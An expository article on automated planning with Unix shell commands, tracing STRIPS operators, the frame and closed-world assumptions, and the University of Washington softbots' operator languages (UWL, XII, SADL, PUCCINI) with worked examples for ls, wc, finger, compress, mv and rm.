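# Unix shell commands as planning operators, and what the operators left out

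## What is a planning operator, and why describe Unix commands with one?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a sequence of actions to reach a stated goal. The program that chooses the actions, the planner, relies entirely on a written description of each action, usually called an operator. An operator gives the conditions that must hold before the action can take place (its preconditions) and the changes the action makes (its effects).

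In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington wrote operators for the commands of Unix, an operating system then common on university machines. They built software agents, called softbots (short for "software robots"), that planned with these operators. A softbot issues commands to a real computer and reads the output, so if an operator doesn't match what its command does, someone can lose a file, a risk that doesn't arise when a planner stacks simulated blocks.

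### Files, directories and the shell

A Unix user works by typing commands to the shell, a program that reads each line and starts the programs it names. The Open Group (2024), the consortium that publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, defines a command as "a directive to the shell to perform a particular task". Many of the commands discussed here deal with files. The command ls lists the files in a directory, mv moves or renames a file, rm deletes a file, wc counts the characters, words and lines in a file, and chmod changes who may use a file.

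*The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1978) describes a file system in which a directory entry holds only a name and a pointer to a file. Two entries in different directories, under different names, can point to the same file, and both have equal status. When a user deletes a file, the system erases one entry and lowers the file's count of remaining entries. It frees the disk space only when the count reaches zero. A name without a leading slash refers to something in the user's current directory, so the same command typed in two places can act on two different files.

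The system records each file's owner, size, permissions, and times of creation, last use and last modification. The permissions to read, write or execute the file are set separately for the owner, the owner's group and everybody else. Directories have permissions too. Moving a file from one directory to another changes the entries in both, so the user needs write permission on both.

### A plan for moving one file

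Suppose a user has a file, report, in a directory named drafts, and wants it in a directory named archive. The user owns both directories but has at some point removed write permission from archive. A planner represents this situation, or state, as a list of facts:

```
in(report, drafts)
writable(drafts)
owned(drafts)
owned(archive)
```

The goal is also a list, containing the single fact in(report, archive). Two simplified operators are enough, one for mv and one for the use of chmod that grants write permission. The letters f, a, b and d are variables that the planner replaces with particular files and directories.

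```
move(f, a, b)
  preconditions: in(f, a), writable(a), writable(b)
  delete:        in(f, a)
  add:           in(f, b)

unlock(d)
  precondition:  owned(d)
  delete:        nothing
  add:           writable(d)
```

If the preconditions of an operator $o$ all appear in the state $S$, the planner computes the next state by striking out one list and writing in the other:

$$S' = (S \setminus \text{Delete}(o)) \cup \text{Add}(o)$$

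The planner can search backward from the goal. Only move adds a fact of the form in(f, b), so the planner picks move(report, drafts, archive) and takes on its preconditions as new goals. Two of them already hold. The third, writable(archive), does not, but unlock(archive) would add it, and the precondition of unlock(archive) already holds. The resulting plan is unlock(archive), then move(report, drafts, archive), which in Unix terms is a chmod followed by an mv.

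A planner can also search forward, trying every action whose preconditions hold now, but this is usually slower. With $b$ actions available at each step and a plan of $n$ steps, blind search has on the order of $b^n$ sequences to try. Forty commands that each take one file, on a machine with a thousand files, give 40,000 possible first steps and 1.6 billion two-step sequences. Backward search considers only actions whose effects are relevant to the goal.

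### What the planner takes for granted

The example relied on two unstated conventions. One is the STRIPS assumption, which says that whatever an operator does not mention stays as it was. This is why the planner still treated drafts as writable after unlock(archive), although the unlock operator does not mention drafts. The name comes from the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a planner for a mobile robot. An earlier system by Cordell Green treated planning purely as theorem proving, and it needed a separate axiom for each thing an action left unchanged, such as one stating that objects keep their positions when the robot moves. With $m$ operators and $n$ kinds of fact, that can approach $m \times n$ extra axioms, and the system may have to reason through them again after every step. This is called the frame problem. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) proposed to list only what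 an operator changes and to "assume that the unnamed relations remain valid in the new world model".

The saving is large, but it shifts the burden onto whoever writes the operator. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), the journal article that followed, gives a small example. When the robot moves to a new spot, the operator has to delete any fact about the direction the robot was facing, even though direction is not among the operator's variables. If the writer forgets that line, the planner keeps using the old direction and cannot detect the error. Fikes and Nilsson also tell readers to keep an operator distinct from the routine that actually moves the robot, and one of their test problems illustrates the difference. Given the goal of turning on a light switch high on a wall, STRIPS took 113 seconds to find a six-step plan: go to a box, climb onto it, climb off, push it to the switch, climb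 on again, turn on the light. The first climb was unnecessary, and the real robot could neither climb boxes nor work light switches. The plan was still correct in the only sense available to a planner, since each step followed from the operators.

The second convention is the closed-world assumption, under which the planner treats any fact missing from its model as false. The planner concluded that archive was not writable because the state didn't list it as writable. Under this rule and the STRIPS assumption together, someone writing an operator cannot mark a fact as uncertain. Fikes and Nilsson meant the delete list to cover facts that might no longer be true. In their system a deleted fact became unprovable, but under the closed-world assumption it becomes false.

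Both conventions can lead to data loss in the file example. Suppose archive already holds a different file named report. The state doesn't list that file, so the planner treats it as nonexistent. Two entries in one directory can't share a name, and the real mv will ordinarily replace the old file with the new one. This replacement is an unlisted effect, something the real command does that its operator does not mention. The plan therefore looks the same whether or not it destroys an old file.

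Classical planning, the standard form of the problem, rests on four further simplifications:

- The planner has complete and correct knowledge of the starting state and of its own actions.
- Nothing changes except through the agent's actions. There are no exogenous events, that is, changes the agent did not cause.
- Each action is indivisible, so the planner never has to consider a state halfway through one.
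- The effects of an action depend only on the action and the state in which it starts, and are therefore fully predictable.

A planner that meets these conditions can be sound, meaning that any plan it returns will reach the goal. Etzioni and Weld (1994) say in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* that this guarantee holds "modulo certain explicit assumptions". However, Andrew Garland and Neal Lesh, one of the softbot researchers, observe in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions* (2002) that most planners get around the frame problem by implicitly assuming that actions and the world have no relationships beyond the specified ones.

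Unix breaks the first two simplifications. Nobody has a list of every file on every machine the softbot can reach, and other users log in and rename or delete things while the planner is working. Unix can break the third too, but Ritchie and Thompson reported that the lack of user-visible locks in their system caused no difficulty in practice, even though two people writing to one file at the same moment could scramble it. The fourth holds up fairly well for a command like rm, which does the same thing every time if the disk is in exactly the same state, but a softbot seldom knows that much about the disk.

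### Why Unix

Unix's poor fit with planning was part of its appeal to the Washington group. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal wanted to move planning research away from toy tasks such as block stacking, and they gave three reasons for using real software. First, building a software agent and running experiments on it takes relatively little money or special expertise, and other groups can get copies and repeat the work. Second, real software presents obstacles that a designer of simulated worlds would not have thought to include. Third, it spares researchers problems that have little to do with planning, such as noisy sensors or the representation of liquids and shapes.

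That last reason comes from a debate over whether AI research should be founded on mobile robots, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks had maintained. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) replied that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments, and that they pull research toward the mechanics of perception and movement. The reply is persuasive about cost but less so about sensing, because perception is also a problem for softbots. A softbot's sensors are commands such as ls and pwd (which prints the current directory). Their output is free of noise, but each command reports on only a small part of the system, and its output can be out of date a moment later.

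According to Etzioni and Weld, the project began in the fall of 1991. The report by Etzioni and colleagues, which circulated from November 1992, described the group's first fully working softbot. Most readers will see the abridged and slightly revised version from 1994. By then the group had given the softbot a more powerful planner and widened its focus from Unix to the Internet, while keeping the same architecture.

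AI researchers had already used Unix as a subject. *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project* (Wilensky, Chin and colleagues, 1988) described a program that answered beginners' questions in English. When a user asked whether rn renames files, it answered that rn is for reading news and that mv renames files. It refused to explain how to crash the system. The program contained a planner, which worked out what the user should type, and it had some knowledge of how plans fail. For example, when it explained how to print another person's file, it warned that the command would not work without read permission.

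The Unix Consultant could not run commands. When a user asked who was on the system, it apologized, said it did not know, and suggested the command `users`. For this reason, Etzioni and colleagues classed it as a sophisticated interface and not a softbot, which issues commands itself. The difference matters when the program is wrong. When asked about `ls -v`, the Consultant replied that `ls` has no such option. Wilensky and colleagues point out that the `ls` of the day ignored options it did not recognize and listed the directory. A person who reads a slightly wrong answer can still decide what to type, but a softbot with a slightly wrong operator issues the command.

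### Rodney

Users gave the Washington softbot, Rodney, goals rather than commands. They could ask it to display any new bulletin-board post containing the word "bicycle", to keep every file in a shared directory readable by the group, or to compress, at midnight, all files larger than 10 megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week.

Rodney had four parts: a planner, a goal manager, a model manager and an executor. The goal manager took requests from the user and decided when to call on the planner. It also handled exogenous events, which the planner could not handle alone. If a user wanted mail when a colleague logged in to a certain machine, the goal manager put the login on a list and periodically had the planner check whether it had happened. The model manager stored the operators and Rodney's information about the world. The executor sent commands to the shell and interpreted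 the output, and it was the only part that interacted with the real system.

A planner with incomplete information can prepare a branch for every contingency, guess and replan when the guess fails, or alternate between planning and looking. Preparing branches doesn't work when the contingencies themselves are unknown. On an unfamiliar machine, for example, a user can't write out in advance the cd and ls commands needed to find a file. A planner can reasonably guess that a file has the right permissions, but guessing where the file is doesn't help when the task is to locate it. Etzioni and colleagues therefore had Rodney alternate between planning and looking.

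They started from SNLP, a planner David McAllester and David Rosenblitt published in 1991. SNLP orders steps only when it has to. It keeps a set of steps and a set of causal links, each recording that one step supplies a fact another step needs. In the file example, a link runs from unlock(archive) to move for the fact writable(archive). If the plan acquired a third step that removed write permission from archive, that step would threaten the link, and the planner would have to place it before the unlock or after the move.

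The one addition in Rodney's version was that the planner could run a step of the unfinished plan at the start of each round. If the step was an `ls`, the planner recorded the files it found and created a choice point, a place to come back to, with the new files as the options. If a step ran but did not help, the planner backtracked to the latest choice point and tried another option. For example, if the goal was to be in the root directory, the planner could run a command that reports the current directory to check whether Rodney was already there. If Rodney was somewhere else, the command would have run correctly without bringing the goal any closer.

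Adding execution removed the planner's formal guarantees. SNLP is sound, and it is complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. Etzioni and colleagues wrote that execution "plays havoc" with those properties, because running a step fixes an order that SNLP would have left open, and new objects keep appearing during the search.

By then the group had written operators for more than forty Unix commands, in its own language, which separates effects on the world from effects on the planner's information. According to the report, when a command failed, the likely cause was a defect in either the operator or the softbot's model of the world. Rodney could not tell which. It backtracked and tried something else, but backtracking revises only the plan, so a file that an earlier step had deleted stayed deleted.

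## How were ls, wc, finger, compress, mv and rm written as operators?

In the file-moving example, each operator had a delete list and an add list describing changes to the disk. Written this way, ls, wc and finger (a command that looks up a user's details) would have two empty lists, so a planner searching backward from its goal would never pick them. But a softbot on an unfamiliar machine depends on such commands to learn what is there.

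The Washington group therefore designed its own languages for writing operators. *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) introduced UWL, the language of Rodney's operators. The planner XII (for "eXecution and Incomplete Information") followed in 1994, and its operators could describe an effect on every file in a directory at once. *Representing Sensing Actions* (Golden and Weld, 1996) presented SADL, the Sensory Action Description Language, which the later planner PUCCINI used.

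### True, false and unknown

In UWL every fact has a truth value, as in ((current.directory rodney dir1) . t). The value can be true (T), false (F) or unknown (U). A fact is unknown if the initial state leaves it out and no step of the plan has changed it since. Given the archive example, a UWL planner would mark writable(archive) as unknown, where the classical planner marked it false, and could plan a step to check. It would also mark as unknown whether an older file named report is present. That helps only if some goal or precondition depends on whether the file is there, because the planner gathers only the information its plan requires.

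Because a missing fact no longer counts as false, XII stores false facts in its database with the value F. Looking up a fact that isn't in the database returns U, unless XII has a separate record that its database contains every true fact of that kind (local closed-world information, or LCW).

Three truth values are a crude model of knowledge. A planner that has narrowed the location of report down to drafts or archive has no way to record the "or", and has to mark both locations as unknown. Logicians had a richer model, which Keith Golden, one of the softbot researchers, later used to define a language of his own. As Golden (1999) explains in *Acting on information*, it works with a relation K between situations, where K(s′, s) holds if everything the agent knows in situation s is consistent with the real situation being s′. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that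 K leaves open. With $n$ yes-or-no facts there are $2^n$ possible situations, and a state of knowledge can be any nonempty set of them:

$$\underbrace{3^n}_{\text{three truth values}} \quad \text{against} \quad \underbrace{2^{2^n}-1}_{\text{sets of possible situations}}$$

For three facts that makes 27 states against 255. For ten facts it makes 59,049 against roughly $1.8 \times 10^{308}$.

Etzioni and colleagues gave a practical reason for choosing the less expressive model. Highly expressive logics of knowledge and belief, they wrote, "have not yielded planning algorithms or implemented planners". That doesn't show that a richer logic could never work, but their own record is decent support for their argument. They had written forty-odd Unix commands in UWL and were working on many more, and XII and PUCCINI, which kept the three values, both ran on real machines.

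### Looking and changing

UWL also separates two kinds of effect. A causal effect, marked cause, changes the world, like the old add and delete lists. An observational effect, marked observe, changes only the planner's information. The planner may learn whether a particular fact is true. For example, pinging a machine named twain has the effect observe(machine.alive(twain), !tv), where !tv will turn out to be true or false. The planner may also learn which object has some property, as when ls lists file names.

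The exclamation mark signals a run-time variable, whose value the planner gets only by running the command. The planner fills in ordinary variables, which have a question mark, such as ?file, beforehand. It can put a run-time variable in later steps of the plan before the variable has a value, for example to send mail to whatever login name finger returns. Bacchus and Petrick (1998), in *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge During Planning and During Execution*, model what the agent knows while planning separately from what it knows after running a command. In their directory listing example, the agent knows while planning that it will learn the file names, but it has the names only after the command has run.

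A planner that can both look and act may change a file when the user wanted it to find one. Suppose a user wants to delete a file named core-dump (Unix writes such a file when a program crashes). The planner adopts the subgoal that some file be named core-dump. Searching directories would eventually achieve this, but so would renaming paper.tex to core-dump, which takes one command. The plan would then delete the user's paper. Etzioni and colleagues draw the general lesson that when a description is meant to identify an object, a planner should not change the world until some other object fits it.

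UWL prevents this with marks on goals and preconditions. Under satisfy, the planner may use any means, causal or observational. Under find-out, it must determine whether the fact is true without changing it. Under hands-off, it may not change the fact. To stop Rodney from deleting files, Etzioni and colleagues suggest a hands-off constraint on the fact that ?file is a file, with ?file left open so that the constraint covers every file.

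### wc in UWL

The published operator for wc uses both kinds of precondition. The comments after the semicolons are added here.

```
(WC ?file)
Preconds:
  (find-out ((isa file.object ?file) . t))          ; ?file is a file
  (find-out ((isa directory.object ?dir) . t))      ; ?dir is a directory
  (find-out ((name ?file ?name) . t))               ; the file goes by ?name
  (find-out ((parent.directory ?file ?dir) . t))    ; and sits in ?dir
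  (satisfy ((protection ?file readable) . t))       ; the softbot may read it
  (satisfy ((current.directory softbot ?dir) . t))  ; and is working in ?dir
Postconds:
  (observe ((character.count ?file !char) . t))     ; learn how many characters
  (observe ((word.count ?file !word) . t))          ; how many words
  (observe ((line.count ?file !line) . t))          ; how many lines
```

No effect mentions ?name, but the softbot needs it to type the command. A bare name refers to something in the current directory, so the softbot also has to be in ?dir. If it is somewhere else, the planner adds a cd, which is allowed because the line about the current directory is marked satisfy. The lines about the file's name and location are marked find-out, so the planner can't make them true by moving or renaming some other file.

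The line about permissions is also marked `satisfy`. If the user asks for the word count of a file that the softbot owns but can't currently read, the planner may add a `chmod`, and the file will stay readable after the count because nothing in the operator restores the old setting. A user who minds has to add a `hands-off` constraint on the file's protection, and then the planner can count the words only if it already has permission to read the file.

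All three of wc's effects are observational, so the planner treats wc as changing nothing and can put it anywhere in a plan without threatening the other steps.

### ls in XII

UWL suited wc because wc on one file always returns three numbers, whereas ls can return any number of names. Rodney handled sets outside the planner. Its goal manager took the files that ls returned and gave the planner the same goal once for each file. XII moved the handling of sets into the operator. The following description is from *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994), again with comments added.

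```
(defoperator LS ((directory ?d) (path ?dp))
  (precond (and
    (satisfy (current.shell csh))          ; the softbot is using the C shell
    (satisfy (current.dir ?d))             ; its current directory is ?d
    (satisfy (protection ?d readable))     ; it may read ?d
    (find-out (pathname ?d ?dp))))         ; it knows the full path of ?d
  (effect
    (forall ((file !f) :in (parent.dir $ ?d))   ; for every file !f in ?d
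      (exists ((path !p) (name !n))        ; there is a path !p and a name !n
        (and (observe (parent.dir !f ?d))  ; the softbot learns that !f is in ?d
             (observe (pathname !f !p))    ; learns its path
             (observe (filename !f !n))))))    ; and learns its name
  (interface
    (execute-unix-command ("ls -a"))       ; type this to the shell
    (sense-func (!f !n !p) (ls-sense ?dp))))   ; read the reply with ls-sense
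```

Facts written without a truth value, as here, count as true. The forall means that after this command the softbot has learned about every file in the directory, so it can conclude that the directory contains no other files.

Whether the claim is true depends on the last two lines, which connect the description to the machine. Plain ls omits names that begin with a dot, a Unix convention for hiding configuration files. If the operator ran "ls" instead of "ls -a", its stated effect would be false in most home directories, and the planner would treat existing files as nonexistent.

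The function ls-sense takes the directory's path, ?dp, as an argument and converts the text that the shell prints into values for !f, !n and !p. Presumably it joins the path to each name, since ls -a prints only the names, which would explain why the operator has to find out the path first. Five years later Golden pointed out that an encoding like this describes ls combined with a wrapper, a second program that interprets the output and updates the planner's database. He objected that the observe notation hides what the output looks like, which a planner needs to know to feed one command's output into another. In his alternative description, ls affects only the output text, which contains a line equal to the name of each file in the directory.

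The wrapper can also introduce errors even when the command is described correctly. For example, a Unix file name can contain a line break. If a parsing function treats each line as one name, it will record two files that don't exist and miss the one that does, and none of the planner's preconditions or effects could show the error.

### compress and the unknown length

For a command that changes files, the third truth value has another use. The compress command shrinks a file, and the file's new length depends on its contents, which the planner seldom has. Golden and colleagues give the relevant line of the operator in a footnote:

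```
(cause (length ?f ?l) U)
```

The effect is causal because the length on disk changes, and its result is U. The classical planner in the file-moving example had no such option, because deleting a fact made it false. Golden and colleagues call this a limited form of uncertainty, in which an operator must include every effect but can leave an effect's outcome unspecified.

Without the line, the STRIPS assumption would apply, and the planner would go on using the old length. With it, XII can protect the information it has gathered. Suppose a plan uses ls -la to get the lengths of all the files in /papers, and another part of the plan compresses myfile.txt. If the compression could fall between the listing and the step that uses the lengths, XII treats it as a threat and moves it before the listing or after that step. Alternatively, XII can try to establish that myfile.txt isn't in /papers.

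Users expect that compress will usually make a file smaller, but the mark U does not record this. PUCCINI could represent an effect with the outcome U but could not run a command to achieve that effect. A planner with only this line about length therefore has no reason to try compress when the goal is to get a file below a certain size.

### finger, and what an agent must know before it acts

The finger command takes a string and prints details of every user whose first name, last name or login name (userid) matches it. In SADL it looks roughly like this, in the simplified version that Golden (1998) gives in *Leap Before You Look*:

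```
action finger(s)
  precond: satisfy(current.shell(csh))        ; the softbot is using the C shell
  effect:  for every !p there are !f, !l, !u  ; for every person !p
    when lastname(!p, s)                      ; if s is the person's last name
      or firstname(!p, s)                     ; or first name
      or userid(!p, s)                        ; or login name
    observe(firstname(!p, !f))                ; learn the first name
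    observe(lastname(!p, !l))                 ; the last name
    observe(userid(!p, !u))                   ; and the login name
```

The condition after "when" is a secondary precondition. The command runs even if no one meets it, but the effects occur only for people who do. SADL's conditional effects and "for every" come from an earlier language called ADL, and its cause and observe marks come from UWL.

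The operator doesn't require the softbot to know anything about the person beforehand. Most earlier work would have included such a requirement, called a knowledge precondition. In 1985 the logician Robert Moore identified two things an agent must know before it can use an action to achieve a result. It must know an executable description of the action, such as "dial 31-24-15" rather than "dial the combination of the safe", and it must know that the action will bring about the result.

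Moore's first requirement caused the softbot group no trouble, because a planner that fills in its variables always produces a command it can type. Golden and Weld argued against building the second into operators, and Golden's example of a safe shows why. Suppose the goal is to find out whether the combination is 31-24-15. The obvious test is to dial it, but if knowing the combination is a precondition of dialing, the agent can't dial 31-24-15 until it has found out whether that combination is right. Nor could it try every combination in turn, which the physicist Richard Feynman estimated would take him four hours. Similarly, listing /papers is a good way to look for aips.tex when its location is unknown, but an ls that required the softbot to know in advance that aips.tex is in /papers would be useless for finding it. A planner might even satisfy the requirement by moving the file into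 /papers, but it would have to find the file first.

With knowledge preconditions, the group needed six operators for finger, and even those did not cover everything the command does. Golden doesn't list them, but they may correspond to the six cases in which the softbot knows one of the three names and wants another. Each extra operator gave the planner another option to search through, so the group had to write more rules to guide the search, and these made the system more brittle. Without knowledge preconditions, one operator was enough.

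Golden says this simplification is safe in what he calls a knowledge-free Markov domain, where an action's effects depend only on the state of the world when it runs, not on what the agent knows. For example, the finger command prints the same lines whether or not the user already knows them. Software and machinery usually meet this condition. Abstract actions such as "get into the safe" usually don't, because they are sketches of plans whose success depends on what the agent knows.

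SADL also changed how a user asks for information. UWL's find-out was hard to combine with a request to change the thing being asked about. In SADL, the mark initially refers to the time when the user gave the goal. The goal initially(P, tv) requires the agent to know, by the end of the plan, whether P was true at that time. The planner can't change P before checking it, because that would destroy the evidence, but it can change P afterward. This makes it easy to write the request "find the file currently named paper.tex and rename it to kr.tex", since the old name applies at the start and the new one at the end.

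### Running the command first and checking afterwards

Without knowledge preconditions, the planner doesn't have to know that a command will work, which makes it difficult to return a plan that is sure to reach the goal. PUCCINI therefore lets the planner assume a secondary precondition, run the command, and check the assumption later. This could happen when a user wants to know who has the login name map and the softbot has no information about any such person.

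1. PUCCINI picks finger with the string map, because one of its effects is to observe a login name.
2. That effect depends on the secondary precondition that map is somebody's first, last or login name. The softbot can't confirm this. It could add to its database that some user has the login name map, but that might be false, and the softbot would then wrongly treat the question as already answered.
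3. PUCCINI instead assumes the precondition and records a commitment to check it. It notices that finger's own output will include the login name, and links that effect back to the assumption.
4. The softbot runs the command. If the output shows a user with the login name map, the assumption was true and the question has its answer. If not, the softbot has learned that the assumption was false, and this attempt fails.

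Golden calls the link in step 3 a verification link. The causal links in SNLP run forward in time, but a verification link runs backward, from an observation to an earlier command that relied on the observed fact. PUCCINI uses one mechanism for both. It drops the requirement that the step that supplies a fact come first, and decides the order during planning. It can also link a command to itself, as with finger, or with an ls that shows whether the file was in the directory all along.

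When PUCCINI checks a command's condition after running the command, it must observe the condition, not make it true, because making it true afterward doesn't show that it was true when the command ran. Nothing may change the condition between the command and the check, or the observation would be about a different state of the disk. Until the check is done, PUCCINI records the command's assumed effects as unknown and holds back any later command whose primary preconditions depend on them.

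Sometimes the check has to be a different command. For example, lpr sends a document to a printer but gives no information about the print job it creates. To learn whether the job exists and what its number is, the softbot has to run lpq after lpr, to list the printer's queue. According to Golden, this problem had stumped the softbot team since the beginning.

Golden tested the idea on ten typical softbot goals, such as displaying every web page linked from both of two professors' home pages. PUCCINI solved all ten. It could solve eight when every check had to come before or within the command that relied on it, and two without any verification links. Golden acknowledges that the last result exaggerates the benefit of these links, because the SADL descriptions of ls and finger are almost impossible to plan with unless a command may check itself.

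Golden also compared PUCCINI with XII, whose operators don't depend on verification links, on the seven goals that XII's set of operators covered. XII solved four. Two of the others needed the mark "initially", which XII lacked, and the third was the print job. On one goal that both solved, XII considered 3,619 plans in about 540 seconds, against PUCCINI's 565 plans in 18 seconds. On another, XII considered fewer plans than PUCCINI and finished sooner. Golden advises caution about these numbers because the two planners were using different operators. The tests do show that the freedom to check later added little work, since PUCCINI considered the same number of plans with and without it on goals it could solve either way.

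A known alternative was to attach probabilities to everything. Golden expected that a probabilistic planner could produce similar plans by testing each candidate against a probability distribution over all possible worlds, but called the amount of computation daunting. The group had made the same argument for UWL six years earlier.

Checking an assumption after running a command suits commands that only read information, such as finger, where a wrong string wastes a second. Golden mentions "dangerous mistakes" and says it would be a bad idea to try every combination on a safe with an alarm. PUCCINI can check before or after acting, so it can handle that case by confirming the condition first. But the rules for verification links, as Golden describes them, cover only whether the assumption is true and the order of the steps, not whether a wrong guess can be undone.

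### mv and rm

This matters most for mv and rm, the two commands about which the published papers give the least detail. Neither Etzioni and colleagues' paper nor Golden's paper on PUCCINI prints an operator for either command, although both discuss moving, renaming or deleting files. *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (Weld, 1994) comes close by describing in words a command to delete every file in a directory, which it says is most naturally given a single effect that applies to all of them.

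The examples indicate which effects the group had in mind. Renaming paper.tex could satisfy a goal about the name core-dump, so some operator must have had a causal effect on a file's name. In XII, moving a file into a directory can invalidate what the planner knows about that directory, which requires a causal effect on parent.dir. The suggested hands-off constraint against deletion can work only if deleting a file makes it false that it is a file. The two operators below illustrate roughly how these effects would look in UWL's notation. They are not quoted from any softbot paper.

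```
(MV ?file ?old ?new)                               ; ILLUSTRATION
Preconds:
  (find-out ((parent.directory ?file ?old) . t))   ; the file is in ?old
  (satisfy ((protection ?old writable) . t))       ; the softbot may change ?old
  (satisfy ((protection ?new writable) . t))       ; and ?new
Postconds:
  (cause ((parent.directory ?file ?old) . f))      ; the file leaves ?old
  (cause ((parent.directory ?file ?new) . t))      ; and is now in ?new

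(RM ?file)                                         ; ILLUSTRATION
Preconds:
  (find-out ((parent.directory ?file ?dir) . t))   ; the file is in ?dir
  (satisfy ((protection ?dir writable) . t))       ; the softbot may change ?dir
Postconds:
  (cause ((parent.directory ?file ?dir) . f))      ; the file leaves ?dir
  (cause ((isa file.object ?file) . f))            ; and no longer exists
```

The illustrated mv is the move operator from the file-moving example with truth values added. Like that operator, it lists no effect on an older file of the same name in ?new. The third truth value, U, doesn't help, because it can only be attached to a listed effect.

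The last line of rm is sometimes wrong, because a file can have more than one directory entry. With the line included, the planner will sometimes treat a file as gone when it survives under another name. Omitting the line makes the planner treat rm as only removing a file from a directory, so the hands-off constraint against deletion no longer blocks rm. To be accurate, the line needs a secondary precondition that no other entry points to the file. UWL's successors could express this, but the planner would have to look for other entries before it could predict what rm will do.

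A softbot also has to check that a file is an unwanted core dump before deleting it, because the check means reading the file, and once rm has removed the last directory entry there is nothing to read. The XII paper names rm as its example of an irreversible action in a passage on completeness. Golden and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of completeness doesn't work for a planner that runs commands while it searches, because such a planner can make a solvable goal unsolvable. They compare the situation to Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man has to open one of two doors and can learn what is behind a door only by opening it. One of the doors is the right one, so a winning plan exists, but no planner can guarantee finding it.

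## How did the planner know it had seen every file, and what if other users changed them?

A user might ask a softbot to write-protect every file in the directory /tex. A classical planner turns this goal into a list of conditions, one for each file in /tex that its state contains. If those files are a.tex and b.tex, the goal becomes "a.tex is write-protected and b.tex is write-protected". The planner treats the list as complete because it makes the closed-world assumption that any file missing from its state does not exist.

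XII dropped that assumption, so its database might list two files in /tex without recording where any other file was. The planner could protect both files and still fail, because it couldn't tell whether "all files in /tex" included others. Etzioni and Weld ran into the same problem with people. If a softbot is asked to send some memos to "Mitchell at CMU" and has a record of one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, it can't conclude that there is only one. Requests containing "not" are also difficult. To fetch all of a researcher's technical reports that aren't already stored locally, the softbot has to be sure which ones are missing from the local disk.

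A single command is often enough for the softbot to know it has seen every object of one kind, even though most of the world is still unknown to it. For example, `finger mitchell@cmu.edu` lists every Mitchell at CMU, and `ls -a` lists every file in a directory. XII stores this knowledge as local closed-world information (LCW).

### Two databases

XII keeps facts in one database, $D_M$, and its LCW records in another, $D_C$. An LCW record contains a pattern $\Phi$ with variables in it, and has this meaning:

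$$\text{LCW}(\Phi):\ \text{for every way } \theta \text{ of filling in the variables, if } \Phi\theta \text{ is true in the world, then } \Phi\theta \in D_M$$

LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)) means that for every file f in /tex, $D_M$ contains the fact that f is there. Without this statement, XII would have to store separately that foo is not in /tex, that bar is not in /tex, and so on for an infinite number of possible files.

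XII answers a question about a fact in up to three steps:

1. It looks for the fact in $D_M$. If the fact is there, the answer is the stored value, T or F.
2. If not, it looks for an LCW record in $D_C$ that covers the question. If it finds one, the answer is F.
3. Otherwise the answer is U.

Shaked and Weld (2003), in *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information*, describe an agent that wants to know whether the root directory contains a file named core. After the agent runs ls, $D_M$ contains neither the fact nor its negation, but $D_C$ has a record that the agent knows every file in the directory, so the agent concludes that core isn't there. Before the ls, the answer would have been U (unknown).

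XII can also combine records. If it has seen all of Smith's files and all the files in /tex, it can list Smith's files in /tex without running another command. A companion paper, *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (Golden, Weld and Etzioni, 1994), gives the rules for drawing conclusions from LCW and for updating it. Later, Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas presented a more general method that is sound, complete and still tractable in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*. Soundness here means that true records never lead to a false conclusion, but a record that has become false since it was made still can.

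XII adds LCW effects to operators automatically, so the people who write operators don't have to. The effects of ls cover every file in the directory, so XII adds an effect creating LCW on the directory's contents. For wc, XII has an axiom that each file has only one word count, so one run of wc on paper.tex gives it LCW on that file's word count. Observational effects can only create LCW, but causal effects can also destroy it. For example, deleting every file in /tex creates LCW on the directory, whatever the softbot knew before, because no files remain.

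With LCW available, XII has two main ways to achieve a goal about "all" files. Sometimes one command covers them all, without XII needing a list of the files. For example, chmod g+r * makes every file in a directory readable by the group. Otherwise XII first seeks LCW and then plans for each file. To print everything in /papers, it runs ls -a, adds a print command for each file found, and executes those commands.

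### Gaining and losing LCW

Suppose /papers holds two files, aips.tex and myfile.txt, and the softbot starts with no information about the directory. The table tracks both databases through six commands. The file lengths are invented, and the table keeps the name myfile.txt after compression, although the real command adds .Z.

| Command | Change in $D_M$ | What $D_C$ records as complete for /papers |
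|---|---|---|
| ls -la | adds aips.tex (4,210 characters) and myfile.txt (9,000) | which files are there; their lengths |
| compress myfile.txt | drops the length of myfile.txt | which files are there |
| ls -la | adds the new length of myfile.txt (5,300) | which files are there; their lengths |
| mv, bringing in xii.tex | adds xii.tex, length unknown | which files are there |
| ls -la | adds the length of xii.tex (2,700) | which files are there; their lengths |
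| mv, taking out aips.tex | aips.tex is no longer in /papers | which files are there; their lengths |

The second row shows what Golden and colleagues call information loss, in which a fact the softbot knew becomes unknown. The fourth row shows domain growth, in which the set gains a member that the softbot knows too little about. The softbot still knows which files are there, because it moved xii.tex itself, but it no longer knows all their lengths. Removing a file doesn't cause this problem, since the softbot still knows the lengths of all the files that remain.

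XII tries to prevent these losses while it is still planning. When a later step depends on LCW, XII protects the LCW with a causal link, as in the earlier example of compress. XII can also handle domain growth by adding a step. If the plan moves xii.tex into /papers, XII can add a step that finds the file's length, so that the record covers that file too. If the plan needs only the lengths of the PostScript files in the directory, XII can instead show that xii.tex is irrelevant by establishing that it isn't a PostScript file.

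XII also has to protect a goal that it reaches with a single command covering many files. After chmod g+r * makes the files in a directory group-readable, a step that creates new.tex there could undo the result, so XII makes sure that new.tex is either group-readable or in another directory by the time the result matters.

### Does LCW save work?

The planner also uses LCW to decide when to stop looking. Golden and colleagues describe a softbot that must find an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. It asks the airline and finds nothing. Unless it has a record that the airline's answer covered every Alaska flight, it will go on to query every travel agent in every directory, including agents listed under several phone numbers. Each query has preconditions that may require their own planning and commands, so the wasted work can grow exponentially with the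 length of the plan.

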